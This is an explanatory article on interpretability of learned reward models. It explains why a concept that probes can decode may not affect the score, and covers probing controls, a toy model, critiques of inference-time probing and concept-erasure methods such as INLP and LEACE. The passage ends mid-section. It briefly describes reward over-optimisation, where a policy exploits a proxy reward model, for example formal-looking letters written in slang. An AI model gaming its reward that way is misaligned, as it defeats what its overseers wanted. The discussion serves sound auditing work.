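# Decodable and causally used concepts in learned reward functions

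## What are decodable and causally used concepts?

A learned reward function is a model that scores a behaviour, a trajectory or a text, and that learns how to score from human feedback instead of using a hand-written formula. Developers use these functions in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system, called the policy, tries out behaviours and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Most people can recognise a helpful answer or a well-cleaned table, but nobody can write down a formula for one, so developers train the reward function on people's judgements and use it to score every behaviour the policy tries.

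In this field, a concept is a property of the scored item that people can name and label, such as the length of a reply or the distance between a robot's hand and a laptop. A concept is decodable when an observer can infer it from the function's internal activations, and causally used when the score depends on how those activations encode it. A decodable concept is not necessarily causally used, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a reward function that scores a chatbot's replies may have activations that show whether a reply is formal or informal, even if formality does not affect the score.

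### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip they preferred. A neural network learned to predict those choices by scoring the clips, while a policy learned to maximise the predicted score. People judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the network scored the rest.

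The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices. If two items i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the probability that a judge prefers i is

P(i ≻ j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs people judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

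The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states explicitly, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Each label also records which reply a person preferred, but not why. If the preferred replies were both more formal and more accurate, a function that scores formality and a function that scores accuracy will have about the same training loss.

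For text, the usual learned reward function is a reward model: a language model whose developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that gives a score. The model reads the prompt and the reply, computes a vector of activations h at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and turns it into the score

r = w·h + b,

where w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. This last layer is the reward head. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of two openly available reward models that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, analysed, h has 4,096 entries and comes out of a stack of 32 layers.

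Reward functions for robots often have a similar division. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) first train an embedding φ, a network that condenses a whole trajectory ξ into a short vector. They then train a second network R, again with the Bradley–Terry formula, to turn φ(ξ) into a score. To train φ, they ask people which two of three trajectories are most similar, and adjust the network until the vectors of that pair are close together and the third is further away. In their simulation of a robot arm, a trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, while the simulated user cared about four quantities, including the hand's distance from a laptop and whether it was carrying things upright. Bobu and colleagues separated the two steps because a network that learns the relevant features and the reward at once, from preference data alone, easily picks up spurious correlations that fail in new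 settings.

### Probes and decodability

A hidden state is the vector of activations that a network computes at a given layer and position; the h in the formula above is the last hidden state before the score. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a concept from hidden states while the network stays frozen. To probe for formality, an auditor has people label a few thousand replies as formal or informal, runs each reply through the reward model and stores the hidden state at one layer. The auditor then fits a probe, such as the logistic regression p(formal) = σ(v·h + c), to part of this data. If the probe labels the remaining replies better than a baseline, formality is decodable from that layer.

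That result depends on the auditor's choices as well as on the reward model. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, therefore define decodability relative to the representation, the family of probes and the tolerated error. In their extreme example, M has a standard normal distribution and the hidden state contains only M². The state carries information about M because it determines M's absolute value, but no probe can recover the sign or predict M with a smaller squared error than always guessing zero. Milder cases are common. For example, signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear probe cannot extract it without further processing.

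A very flexible probe has the opposite fault, because it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recover parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags, which a probe can do only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe could learn random tags nearly as well as real parts of speech, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

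*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but disputes this one. The control task hardly resembles language, because "love" always has the same tag, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb, and because the best possible model only memorises. The word-level control would not work for formality anyway, since no probe can predict random labels for replies it has never seen. More useful comparisons are the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, a probe on a network with random weights, and a probe on the language model before it was trained to give scores.

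*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted linear probes to the final hidden states of existing reward models for six concepts, including helpfulness and verbosity. On the easier version of the tasks, which had two labels per concept, two reward models built on LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6% and 77.9%. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, reached 75.2%, so most of what the probes could read was available without a reward head. Five of the reward models, from 2 to 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which looks like the share of one label in the test set. If so, a probe that always guessed that label would have done as well.

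If the formal replies in the labelled data are also longer, a probe for formality can succeed by detecting length instead. A probe may also fail even though the concept is present, because the concept takes a form the probe cannot express or because the sample is too small. Su and Zhang audited a benchmark on recognising the intentions of drones from video and calculated that their probes would reliably have detected only correlations of about 0.6 or more. They observed a correlation of 0.08, so they could not tell whether the signal was present.

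### Use as the effect of an intervention

A concept is causally used when changing only its encoding inside the network changes the reward. To test this for formality, an auditor keeps the reply the same, edits the hidden state to encode "informal" instead of "formal", runs the rest of the computation and compares the new reward with the original. Researchers make such edits by erasing a concept from the hidden states, or by swapping in or adding activations. It is difficult to make an edit that changes only formality.

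Suppose that h has only two entries. The first is +1 for a formal reply and −1 for an informal one, the second measures how accurate the reply is, and b is zero. A probe that reads the first entry never makes a mistake. What formality does to the score depends entirely on w:

- With w = (0, 1), the score is the accuracy of the reply, and flipping the first entry changes nothing.
- With w = (0.5, 1), the flip from informal to formal adds one point, enough to turn an even comparison into a 73% preference.
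- With w = (−0.5, 1), the same flip costs one point.

The probe's accuracy is 100% in every case, so it doesn't show how large the effect of formality is, or even whether formality helps or hurts. Su and Zhang prove that decodability does not imply use. Their construction is like the first case, with one part of the representation carrying the concept and an independent part determining the output.

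*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap between decodable and causally used concepts with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is associations, the next is the effects of interventions, and the highest is counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether a particular reply would have scored lower if its hidden state had encoded informality. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. The paper's example is a chatbot's refusal to answer. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there, but this does not show that the layer produces refusals, because something computed earlier could be driving both the activations and the refusal. Similarly, if a model gives formal replies high scores and a layer's activations predict formality,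 this does not show that the layer produces the high scores.

Other fields make this distinction too. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates four aspects of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether anything downstream uses it. For example, a rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in a format that is easy to read, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find the food. Information that is both relevant and easy to read can still go unused.

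Whether an intervention shows that a model uses a concept can depend on where the intervention is made. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports experiments on language models that infer a task from a few examples in their prompt. Probes identified the task from the activations with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activations at any single position with those from another task never transferred that other task. Replacing them at nearly all the example positions at once did. The models therefore used the task information, even though single-position edits could not show it. Similarly, if an auditor edits formality at a single token and the score doesn't change, that is weaker evidence about the reward model as a whole than about that token.

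### Correlations and rewarded attributes

Two other findings are often mistaken for evidence that a reward function uses a concept. One is that formality correlates with the score across a collection of replies. The other is that formality is a rewarded attribute, meaning a property that changes the reward when it alone is changed in the input.

| Finding about formality | What the auditor does | What the auditor sees |
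|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Fits a probe to frozen hidden states | The probe beats a baseline on new replies |
| Correlated with the score | Scores many existing replies | Formal replies score higher, or lower, on average |
| Rewarded attribute | Rewrites a reply in a formal register and keeps the rest the same | The two versions get different scores |
| Causally used | Changes only the encoding of formality inside the network | The score changes although the text does not |

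The correlation is the weakest of these as evidence about the score, since people who write formally may also check their facts, and the score could depend on accuracy instead. A rewrite that keeps the facts constant rules out that explanation, but it doesn't show which activations formality affects the score through. The reward model might deduct points for contractions such as "don't" using activations unrelated to the encoding that the probe found. Formality would then be a rewarded attribute even though the model didn't use the decodable encoding of it to compute the score.

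The rewrite can also show no effect when an edit to the encoding shows a large one. This would happen if the encoding of formality raised the score by one point and the longer words of formal prose lowered it by one point through another path. Su and Zhang define "use" differently, by a change to the state of the world that the system observes, so their term is closer to the rewarded attribute than to causal use as defined here.

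### What goes wrong when the probe is the only evidence

An accurate probe for formality does not show that the reward model judges replies by their formality, though published work makes similar inferences. Huo and colleagues set out to identify which concepts a reward model relies on for a given reply. They group the model's hidden states by label, compute the centre of each group and measure how close the new reply's hidden state is to those centres, taking a small distance as a sign of reliance. The calculation uses neither w nor any change to h, so a concept that the reward head ignores could pass the test. The distance may still be useful. Huo and colleagues used it to gauge confidence in the reward and report a gain of 5.2 points in win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot replies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using probes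 to generate hypotheses that interventions then test, and lists the evaluation of alignment or safety among the inappropriate uses of probes.

The mistake matters because people train policies to maximise these scores. Suppose a company wants its assistant to write formal letters, and nearly all the formal letters in its comparison data open with "Dear Sir or Madam". The reward model may encode formality but still base its score on the opening. On letters like those in the data, formal letters score higher, so a probe that decodes formality seems to confirm that the model rewards it. A policy trained to maximise the score can then write letters that open correctly and continue in slang, because the slang doesn't lower the score.

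This failure is an example of reward over-optimisation, in which results get worse as the policy pursues a reward model that is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Christiano and colleagues found that continuing to collect comparisons while the policy trained stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function. For the letter-writing company, testing the reward model on held-out pairs from the original data would be a poor substitute for collecting new comparisons, because in those pairs too the formal letters are the ones with the right opening.

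## Why can a concept be decoded from a reward model that does not use it?

People who infer use from a probe usually reason like this:

1. A probe decodes formality from the reward model's hidden states.
2. The reward model computes its score from those hidden states.
3. Therefore the score relies on formality.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. A tax office computes a person's bill from a form that shows their name, but the bill doesn't depend on the name. The argument also needs the premise that the calculation of the score from the hidden states responds to the part of them that carries formality. A probe can't show this, because the auditor fits it without using that calculation.

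*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many regions of the visual system, but activity in only some of those regions predicts how the person categorises the object.

### A toy model

Suppose that the last hidden state of a reward model has two entries, h = (q, g), where q measures the quality of a reply and g its formality. Careful writers tend to be formal, so

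g = 0.8q + 0.6e,

where e is the part of formality that has nothing to do with quality. The variables q and e are independent, with mean zero and variance one. This gives g a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with q. The reward is r = 2q, so the reward head has weights w = (2, 0).

A probe that reads the second entry recovers formality exactly. Formality has a correlation of 0.8 with the reward, and regressing reward on formality gives a slope of 1.6. A reply that is one unit more formal therefore scores 1.6 points higher on average, which corresponds to an 83% preference in the Bradley–Terry model. But raising formality, g, while holding q fixed does not change the score, because the head gives g a weight of zero.

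A regression on both q and g would correctly give formality a coefficient of zero, but only because the auditor knows to control for quality and can measure it. With a hidden state of 4,096 entries, an auditor may not know which variables to control for, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts it encodes.

### What inference-time probing measures

*Probing Preference Representations*, by Wang, Huo and colleagues, introduced MRMBench, a benchmark of probing tasks for reward models. They write in the abstract that inference-time probing "identifies the dimensions used during the reward prediction", where the dimensions are concepts such as harmlessness and verbosity. This method, described earlier, takes a short distance ‖h − c‖ between a reply's hidden state h and the centre c of a labelled group as a sign that the reward relies on the labelled concept.

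This distance adds up differences in every direction of the hidden state, but the reward depends on only one direction, w. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, 4,095 independent directions affect the distance without affecting the reward. In the toy model, the centre of the replies with above-average formality is about (0.64, 0.80). A reply at that point and another at (0.64, 3.80) both score 1.28, and formality plays no part in either score. Their distances from the centre are 0 and 3, so the method would wrongly indicate strong reliance on formality for the first reply and weak reliance for the second.

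In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot refused a request for instructions on making a pipe bomb, and the hidden state lay close to the harmlessness centres. Those centres come from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, while the centres for the other five concepts come from HelpSteer. The hidden state may have been close to the harmlessness centres just because the exchange looks more like PKU-SafeRLHF, which is a simpler possible explanation than the reward depending on harmlessness.

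Wang and colleagues never edit a hidden state or a reply to see whether the reward changes. The 5.2-point gain in win rate came from discarding, during training, any reply whose hidden state was more than 140 units from the nearest centre. Discarding the same number of replies at random lowered the win rate from 57.3% to 54.3%, so the gain probably did not come from training on fewer replies. However, the filter uses only the distance to the nearest centre, whichever concept that centre belongs to. It can therefore separate replies that resemble the labelled data from those that don't, but it can't show which concept produced a reward.

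The paper also reports that, across ten reward models, probe accuracy on each concept correlated at more than 0.8 with the win rate of the policies trained with those models. The models differed in their base model and in the number of comparisons they were trained on, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000. More data could improve both probe accuracy and the policies, whether or not the reward depends on the concepts.

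### Information inherited from pretraining

A reward model starts out as a language model trained to predict text. This encourages the model to encode formality before any training on human preferences, because formality helps predict which words come next. Slang, for example, rarely follows "Dear Sir or Madam". The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't penalise information that the score doesn't need, so much of that information can remain after training on comparisons.

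It is hard to tell from MRMBench how much reward models inherit from pretraining. Probes reached 75.2% on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which this report earlier called an ordinary chat model, as its name suggests. But Wang and colleagues describe their five baselines as models with reward training on open preference data. If that is true of this one, the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of pretraining.

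An experiment on smaller networks that predate today's reward models does isolate it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help identify the right answers. They then probed the networks for tense using sentences in the past and present tenses. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object, and compared each network with one trained on an equally large sample of unfiltered pairs.

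The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Word vectors at the start | Property in the training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Varies | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pretrained | Constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Varies | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
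| Random | Constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant changed probe accuracy by less than one point in every case. Starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones lowered probe accuracy by about 10 to 20 points. Much of the information the probes decoded was therefore already in the networks before they learned the task.

Pretraining isn't the whole explanation, because the networks with random vectors still beat guessing. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. It didn't affect the correct answer, but a probe could still detect it considerably better than chance. The probes did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, although those networks did the task about as well. Large networks may have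 room for information they don't need, and reward models are far larger than any network in this experiment.

The experiment shows only that networks encode properties they don't need. Tense could still affect a network's answers, even though it carries no information about which answers are right, and Ravichander and colleagues did not edit the hidden states to check. An auditor could apply the same design to a reward model by training it only on comparisons between formal replies and then probing it for formality.

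### Directions the reward head ignores

At the last layer, a change δ to the hidden state changes the score by w·δ. If δ is at right angles to w, the score stays the same, as it does for formality in the toy model. In a large hidden state, most directions are nearly at right angles to w. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√4096 = 1/64, so a step along a random direction typically changes the score about 1/64 as much as an equally long step along w. Real concepts don't have random directions, so this is only a starting expectation, but a concept that didn't help fit the preference data could easily end up with almost no effect on the score.

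Training on comparisons also doesn't determine how a reward model scores anything that both replies share. Suppose the prompt is a legal question and the hidden states for both replies encode this in the same way. The topic then adds the same amount to both scores, so the loss is the same whether the head gives the topic a large weight or none. A probe could therefore decode the topic perfectly, and the topic could even change the scores, without the topic affecting any choice between two replies to the same prompt.

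An auditor who has found a direction v for formality in the last layer can check w·v, but the result applies only to that layer. A concept direction that is orthogonal to w in an earlier layer can still affect the reward, because later layers can turn it into a change along w.

### Correlation with a concept that is used

If the hidden state in the toy model contained only q, a probe for formality could use only quality. If it labelled a reply formal whenever q was above zero, it would be right 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π = 79.5% of the time. The auditor would find that formality was decodable with about 80% accuracy, even though the hidden state contained nothing about formality beyond what quality implies.

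*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with grammatical categories. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so a probe can decode the category by detecting the word. The paper's remedy is an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction and predicts the activations from a list of labelled features. The researcher removes one feature at a time and measures how much worse the prediction gets. If removing the grammatical category makes no difference while word identity is still on the list, the category adds nothing to the prediction beyond what word identity provides.

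Reversing the probe also puts the features on a common scale, unlike decoding accuracy. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These accuracies don't show whether speaker or speech sound accounts for more of the activations, because the two tasks differ in their labels and difficulty.

For a reward model, an auditor could enter length, accuracy and formality together and see what formality adds. This would detect the case in which the hidden state contains only quality, but not the original toy model, where formality has its own entry that the reward head ignores. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational and cannot establish what role a feature plays in the model's computations.

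### Probes that compute the concept themselves

Formality is made up of smaller features, such as greetings, contractions, vocabulary and sentence length. A reward model may encode each of these separately and never combine them, and the reward might depend on greetings alone. A probe trained on formality labels learns to combine the features, so its accuracy partly reflects the probe's training rather than anything the reward model computes.

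The control tasks described earlier measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang subtract a probe's accuracy on random tags from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. For parts of speech, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. On a harder task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on real sentence structure and 93.0% on a random version.

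Most of that flexibility was unnecessary. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of the part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on random tags fell by about 12 points, while accuracy on real parts of speech fell by only 0.1. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's flexibility, did not reliably help. Hewitt and Liang also found that the more flexible probe often mislabelled the "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun. They suspect that it combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun, which the linear probe was less able to do.

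A high score on random tags may partly reflect the hidden states, however, and not just the probe's ability to memorise. Control tasks rest on the assumption that the hidden states contain nothing about the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running the same probes on a network with random weights, and accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe has to recognise the word, and some hidden states make this easier than others. Selectivity therefore depends on the network as well as on the probe.

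### Concepts that become readable before they become causal

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked decodability and causal effect during the training of six Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, none of which is a reward model. At eight points in training, Xun fitted linear probes for a target variable in four kinds of task, then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and tested whether this changed the model's margin for the correct answer more than adding random directions of the same length did.

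The probes were nearly perfect from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. At every model size they had an AUROC of at least 0.990, which means they ranked a positive example above a negative one at least 99% of the time. But the effect of the edits was within the range expected from random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the five exceptions made the correct answer less likely, all within the first 2,000 steps. About two exceptions would occur by chance, so these five are only weak evidence that the edits had an effect.

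Xun also found that the component of the hidden state along the probe's direction grew during training, by a factor of 57 in the largest model, while the effect of the edit stayed tiny. Xun concludes that the network encodes the variable more and more strongly while its output depends on it less and less in relative terms. Another explanation is that the edits, which had a length of one and changed a single site, were too small. An edit of fixed size will look weaker as the signal grows, even if the network uses that signal. Xun replies that the effect was flat at every strength tested. But in the two largest models, a random edit typically had an effect of about 0.03, larger than the largest effect of any probe direction in the study (0.016), so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed in those models. A replication on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave similar results, but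 Xun rates it as weak under rules fixed in advance.

Larger edits can have large effects early in training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) edited the hidden states of Pythia models on a task that required recalling which item in the prompt belonged to which name. Each edit was half as long as the hidden state. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model after 8,000 training steps, pushing the hidden state towards the correct item fixed 239 of 298 errors, while random pushes of the same length fixed 12. After 1,000 steps, the same method fixed only 9 of 324 errors, compared with 5 for random pushes.

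These results don't directly contradict Xun's because the tasks differ, but they make it harder to treat a failed small edit as proof that a concept has no influence. Ravulapalli and Chadha themselves point out that a successful large edit doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction.

They also construct a case that misleads in the opposite way. A model chooses between two answers with scores 0 and Z − 2, where Z is either 0 or 1. It always chooses the first answer, so it seems not to use Z, but changing Z from 0 to 1 raises the second score from −2 to −1. Similarly, a reward model might always score an accurate reply above a formal one and still add half a point for formality. An auditor who recorded only which reply scored higher would miss the half point.

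### How far decodability is evidence of use

A good defence of probing is that a linear probe tests whether information is in a format that later stages can use. Baker and colleagues compare information in an awkward format to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only to those who have the key. A very flexible probe may decode information that the rest of the network cannot.

This defence is especially strong at the last layer of a reward model, because the reward head is itself a linear function of the hidden state. With different weights, the head could have decoded any concept that a linear probe can decode there. But it may not use that concept with the weights it has. Hu and colleagues cite amnesic probing experiments in which a probe's accuracy did not necessarily track how important a concept was to the output.

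Ravichander and colleagues note that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. The reward is a linear function of the last hidden state, so if no such function correlates with formality, the reward doesn't either, and formal and informal replies get the same average score.

A failed probe is stronger evidence about whether a reward model uses a concept than a successful one. Suppose, for illustration, that probes can decode 95% of the concepts a reward model uses and 80% of those it doesn't. If a concept has a 50% chance of being used before probing, a successful probe raises that probability to 54%, while a failed probe lowers it to 20%.

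A linear probe can still miss a concept that the model uses. Suppose a reward model prefers replies of about 200 words, and its last hidden state encodes only how far a reply is from that length. If the replies in the sample are spread evenly around 200 words, a linear probe for length on that state finds nothing, because replies that are equally far above and below 200 words have the same encoding. Yet the model uses length, since an edit that made an earlier layer encode 300 words instead of 200 would lower the score. Linear probes are also a poorer guide to what the model can use in earlier layers than in the last, because the layers that follow can perform non-linear computations.

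Probes can also miss small effects. If a concept has a correlation of 0.1 with the reward, a probe that relies on this correlation alone may label only about 53% of replies correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Each MRMBench test set contains about 1,000 replies, so the standard error is 1.6 points and the probe's accuracy would be hard to distinguish from chance. In the invented example, if probes missed 15% of the concepts in use instead of 5%, a failed probe would only lower the probability that the model uses the concept to 43%.

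## What does removing a concept from the activations show?

Erasure is one way to test whether a reward model uses a concept that a probe can decode, such as formality. The auditor edits the hidden states so that a probe can no longer decode formality, then compares the model's new scores with the original ones.

Removing formality from the activations should change the model's scores if the model uses formality, and leave them unchanged otherwise. But the edit can also remove information about quality, which changes the scores of a model that never used formality. It can also miss a second encoding of formality that the model does use.

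### Projecting out a direction

The simplest erasure removes one direction from the hidden state. If p is a vector of length one that stands for formality, p·h measures how far the hidden state h extends along p, and

h′ = h − (p·h)p

removes that component while leaving everything at right angles to p intact. With p = (0, 1), for example, the hidden state (3, 4) becomes (3, 0).

In the last layer of a reward model, the auditor can calculate the effect on the score without running the model again. Putting h′ into the formula for the score gives

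w·h′ + b = (w − (w·p)p)·h + b.

Projecting p out of every hidden state therefore has the same effect on scores as replacing the reward head's weights w with w − (w·p)p. Each reply's score changes by −(w·p)(p·h), where h is the reply's hidden state. This change is zero for every reply if w is at right angles to p.

In the toy model from the previous section, the hidden state is h = (q, g), where q is quality and g is formality. The two have a correlation of 0.8, and the reward is 2q. Suppose an auditor labels a reply formal when g is above zero and fits a logistic regression to these labels. With enough data, the regression's weight vector points along (0, 1), since g alone determines the label. Projecting out this direction turns the hidden state into (q, 0) and leaves the reward at 2q. The auditor correctly concludes that the head doesn't use formality.

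Yet a new probe can decode formality by inferring it from quality, with the 79.5% accuracy calculated earlier. One projection therefore did not remove all information about formality.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed repeating the projection until linear classifiers have nothing left to find. They developed this method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. It has three steps:

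1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states onto the classifier's nullspace, which removes every direction the classifier uses.
3. Fit a new classifier to the projected states and repeat, until no classifier beats always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male and female associations. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can decode. A linear reward head can't use what remains, but if the erasure is done in an earlier layer, later layers might be able to use it.

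In the toy model, the second round of INLP finds the direction (1, 0), the only one left. Projecting it out turns every hidden state into (0, 0), so all replies get the same score. An auditor who saw only the start and the end might conclude that the reward depended entirely on formality, when removing quality was what eliminated the score differences.

### LEACE and the condition it guarantees

Mean projection removes the direction from the average hidden state of informal replies to the average hidden state of formal ones, so it doesn't require training a classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

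*LEACE* (2023) proves what a linear erasure has to achieve and derives the smallest edit that achieves it. The paper and its method are both named for least-squares concept erasure. A hidden state has what the paper calls linear guardedness when linear predictors of the concept do no better than a constant guess. This happens if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every label or, equivalently, no entry of the hidden state has any covariance with the labels.

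One direction of the theorem, which covers convex losses such as the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression, has a short proof. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on the formal replies is at least as large as its loss at their average hidden state, and the same is true for the informal replies. If the two averages are equal, a constant prediction equal to the predictor's output at that shared average does at least as well as the predictor itself.

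For a concept with two labels, the LEACE edit is

h′ = h − s · (s·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (s·Σ⁻¹s),

where s is the difference between the two average hidden states, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The fraction is, up to a constant factor, the output of a linear probe fitted by least squares. LEACE thus estimates how formal each reply is and subtracts a matching multiple of s. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that projecting out a steering direction, a vector that stands for the concept, is a special case of LEACE for hidden states whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one.

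The guarantee doesn't extend to rankings, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Suppose that after erasure every informal reply scores 0, while nine in ten formal replies score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both groups average 0, yet a formal reply outscores an informal one 90% of the time. This matters because developers use reward models mainly to rank replies.

### Amnesic probing in BERT

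Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test what information a model relies on. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them, and used INLP to remove six grammatical properties, one at a time, from its last hidden states. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input also included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

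Deleting hundreds of directions harms almost any network, whatever those directions encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each deletion with removing the same number of random directions, and counted a property as used only if its removal did more damage. In a selectivity control, they attached the correct labels to the erased hidden states and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the damage.

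The last three columns of the table give BERT's accuracy at predicting words, and all figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | After erasure | After random removal | With labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
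| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe could decode the start and end of phrases far better than chance, but removing this information from the activations did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to estimate it well.

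Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, after the part-of-speech information was removed, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a".

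The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret. BERT's hidden states have 768 entries, and INLP removed 738 directions. When the target word was hidden, INLP removed 820, and accuracy was 4.67% both after INLP and after removing random directions. Both removals probably deleted everything in the hidden state, so the comparison provides no evidence about grammar.

### Smaller edits, smaller effects

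*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with more precise erasure. INLP took between 240 and 779 projections, while mean projection and LEACE needed one per label, or 12 to 45. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy after each kind of removal. Accuracy before removal was again 94.1%.

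| Property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, two of the three properties failed the random control, because removing random directions did more damage. With mean projection and LEACE, all three passed. Returning the correct labels also restored accuracy to nearly 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but to only 87.1% for grammatical relations after INLP.

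The estimated importance of a property depends heavily on the method used to remove it. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 85 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of the drop with INLP therefore came from deleting other information.

The erasure method can also change which layer shows the largest effect. When *LEACE* reran amnesic probing for parts of speech one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions from the hidden states, compared with 17 for LEACE, yet a classifier could still decode some part-of-speech information after INLP.

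### Measuring the effect on a reward

Elazar and colleagues could check BERT's predictions against the word in the original text. A reward model has no correct score to compare with, so an auditor has to measure something else:

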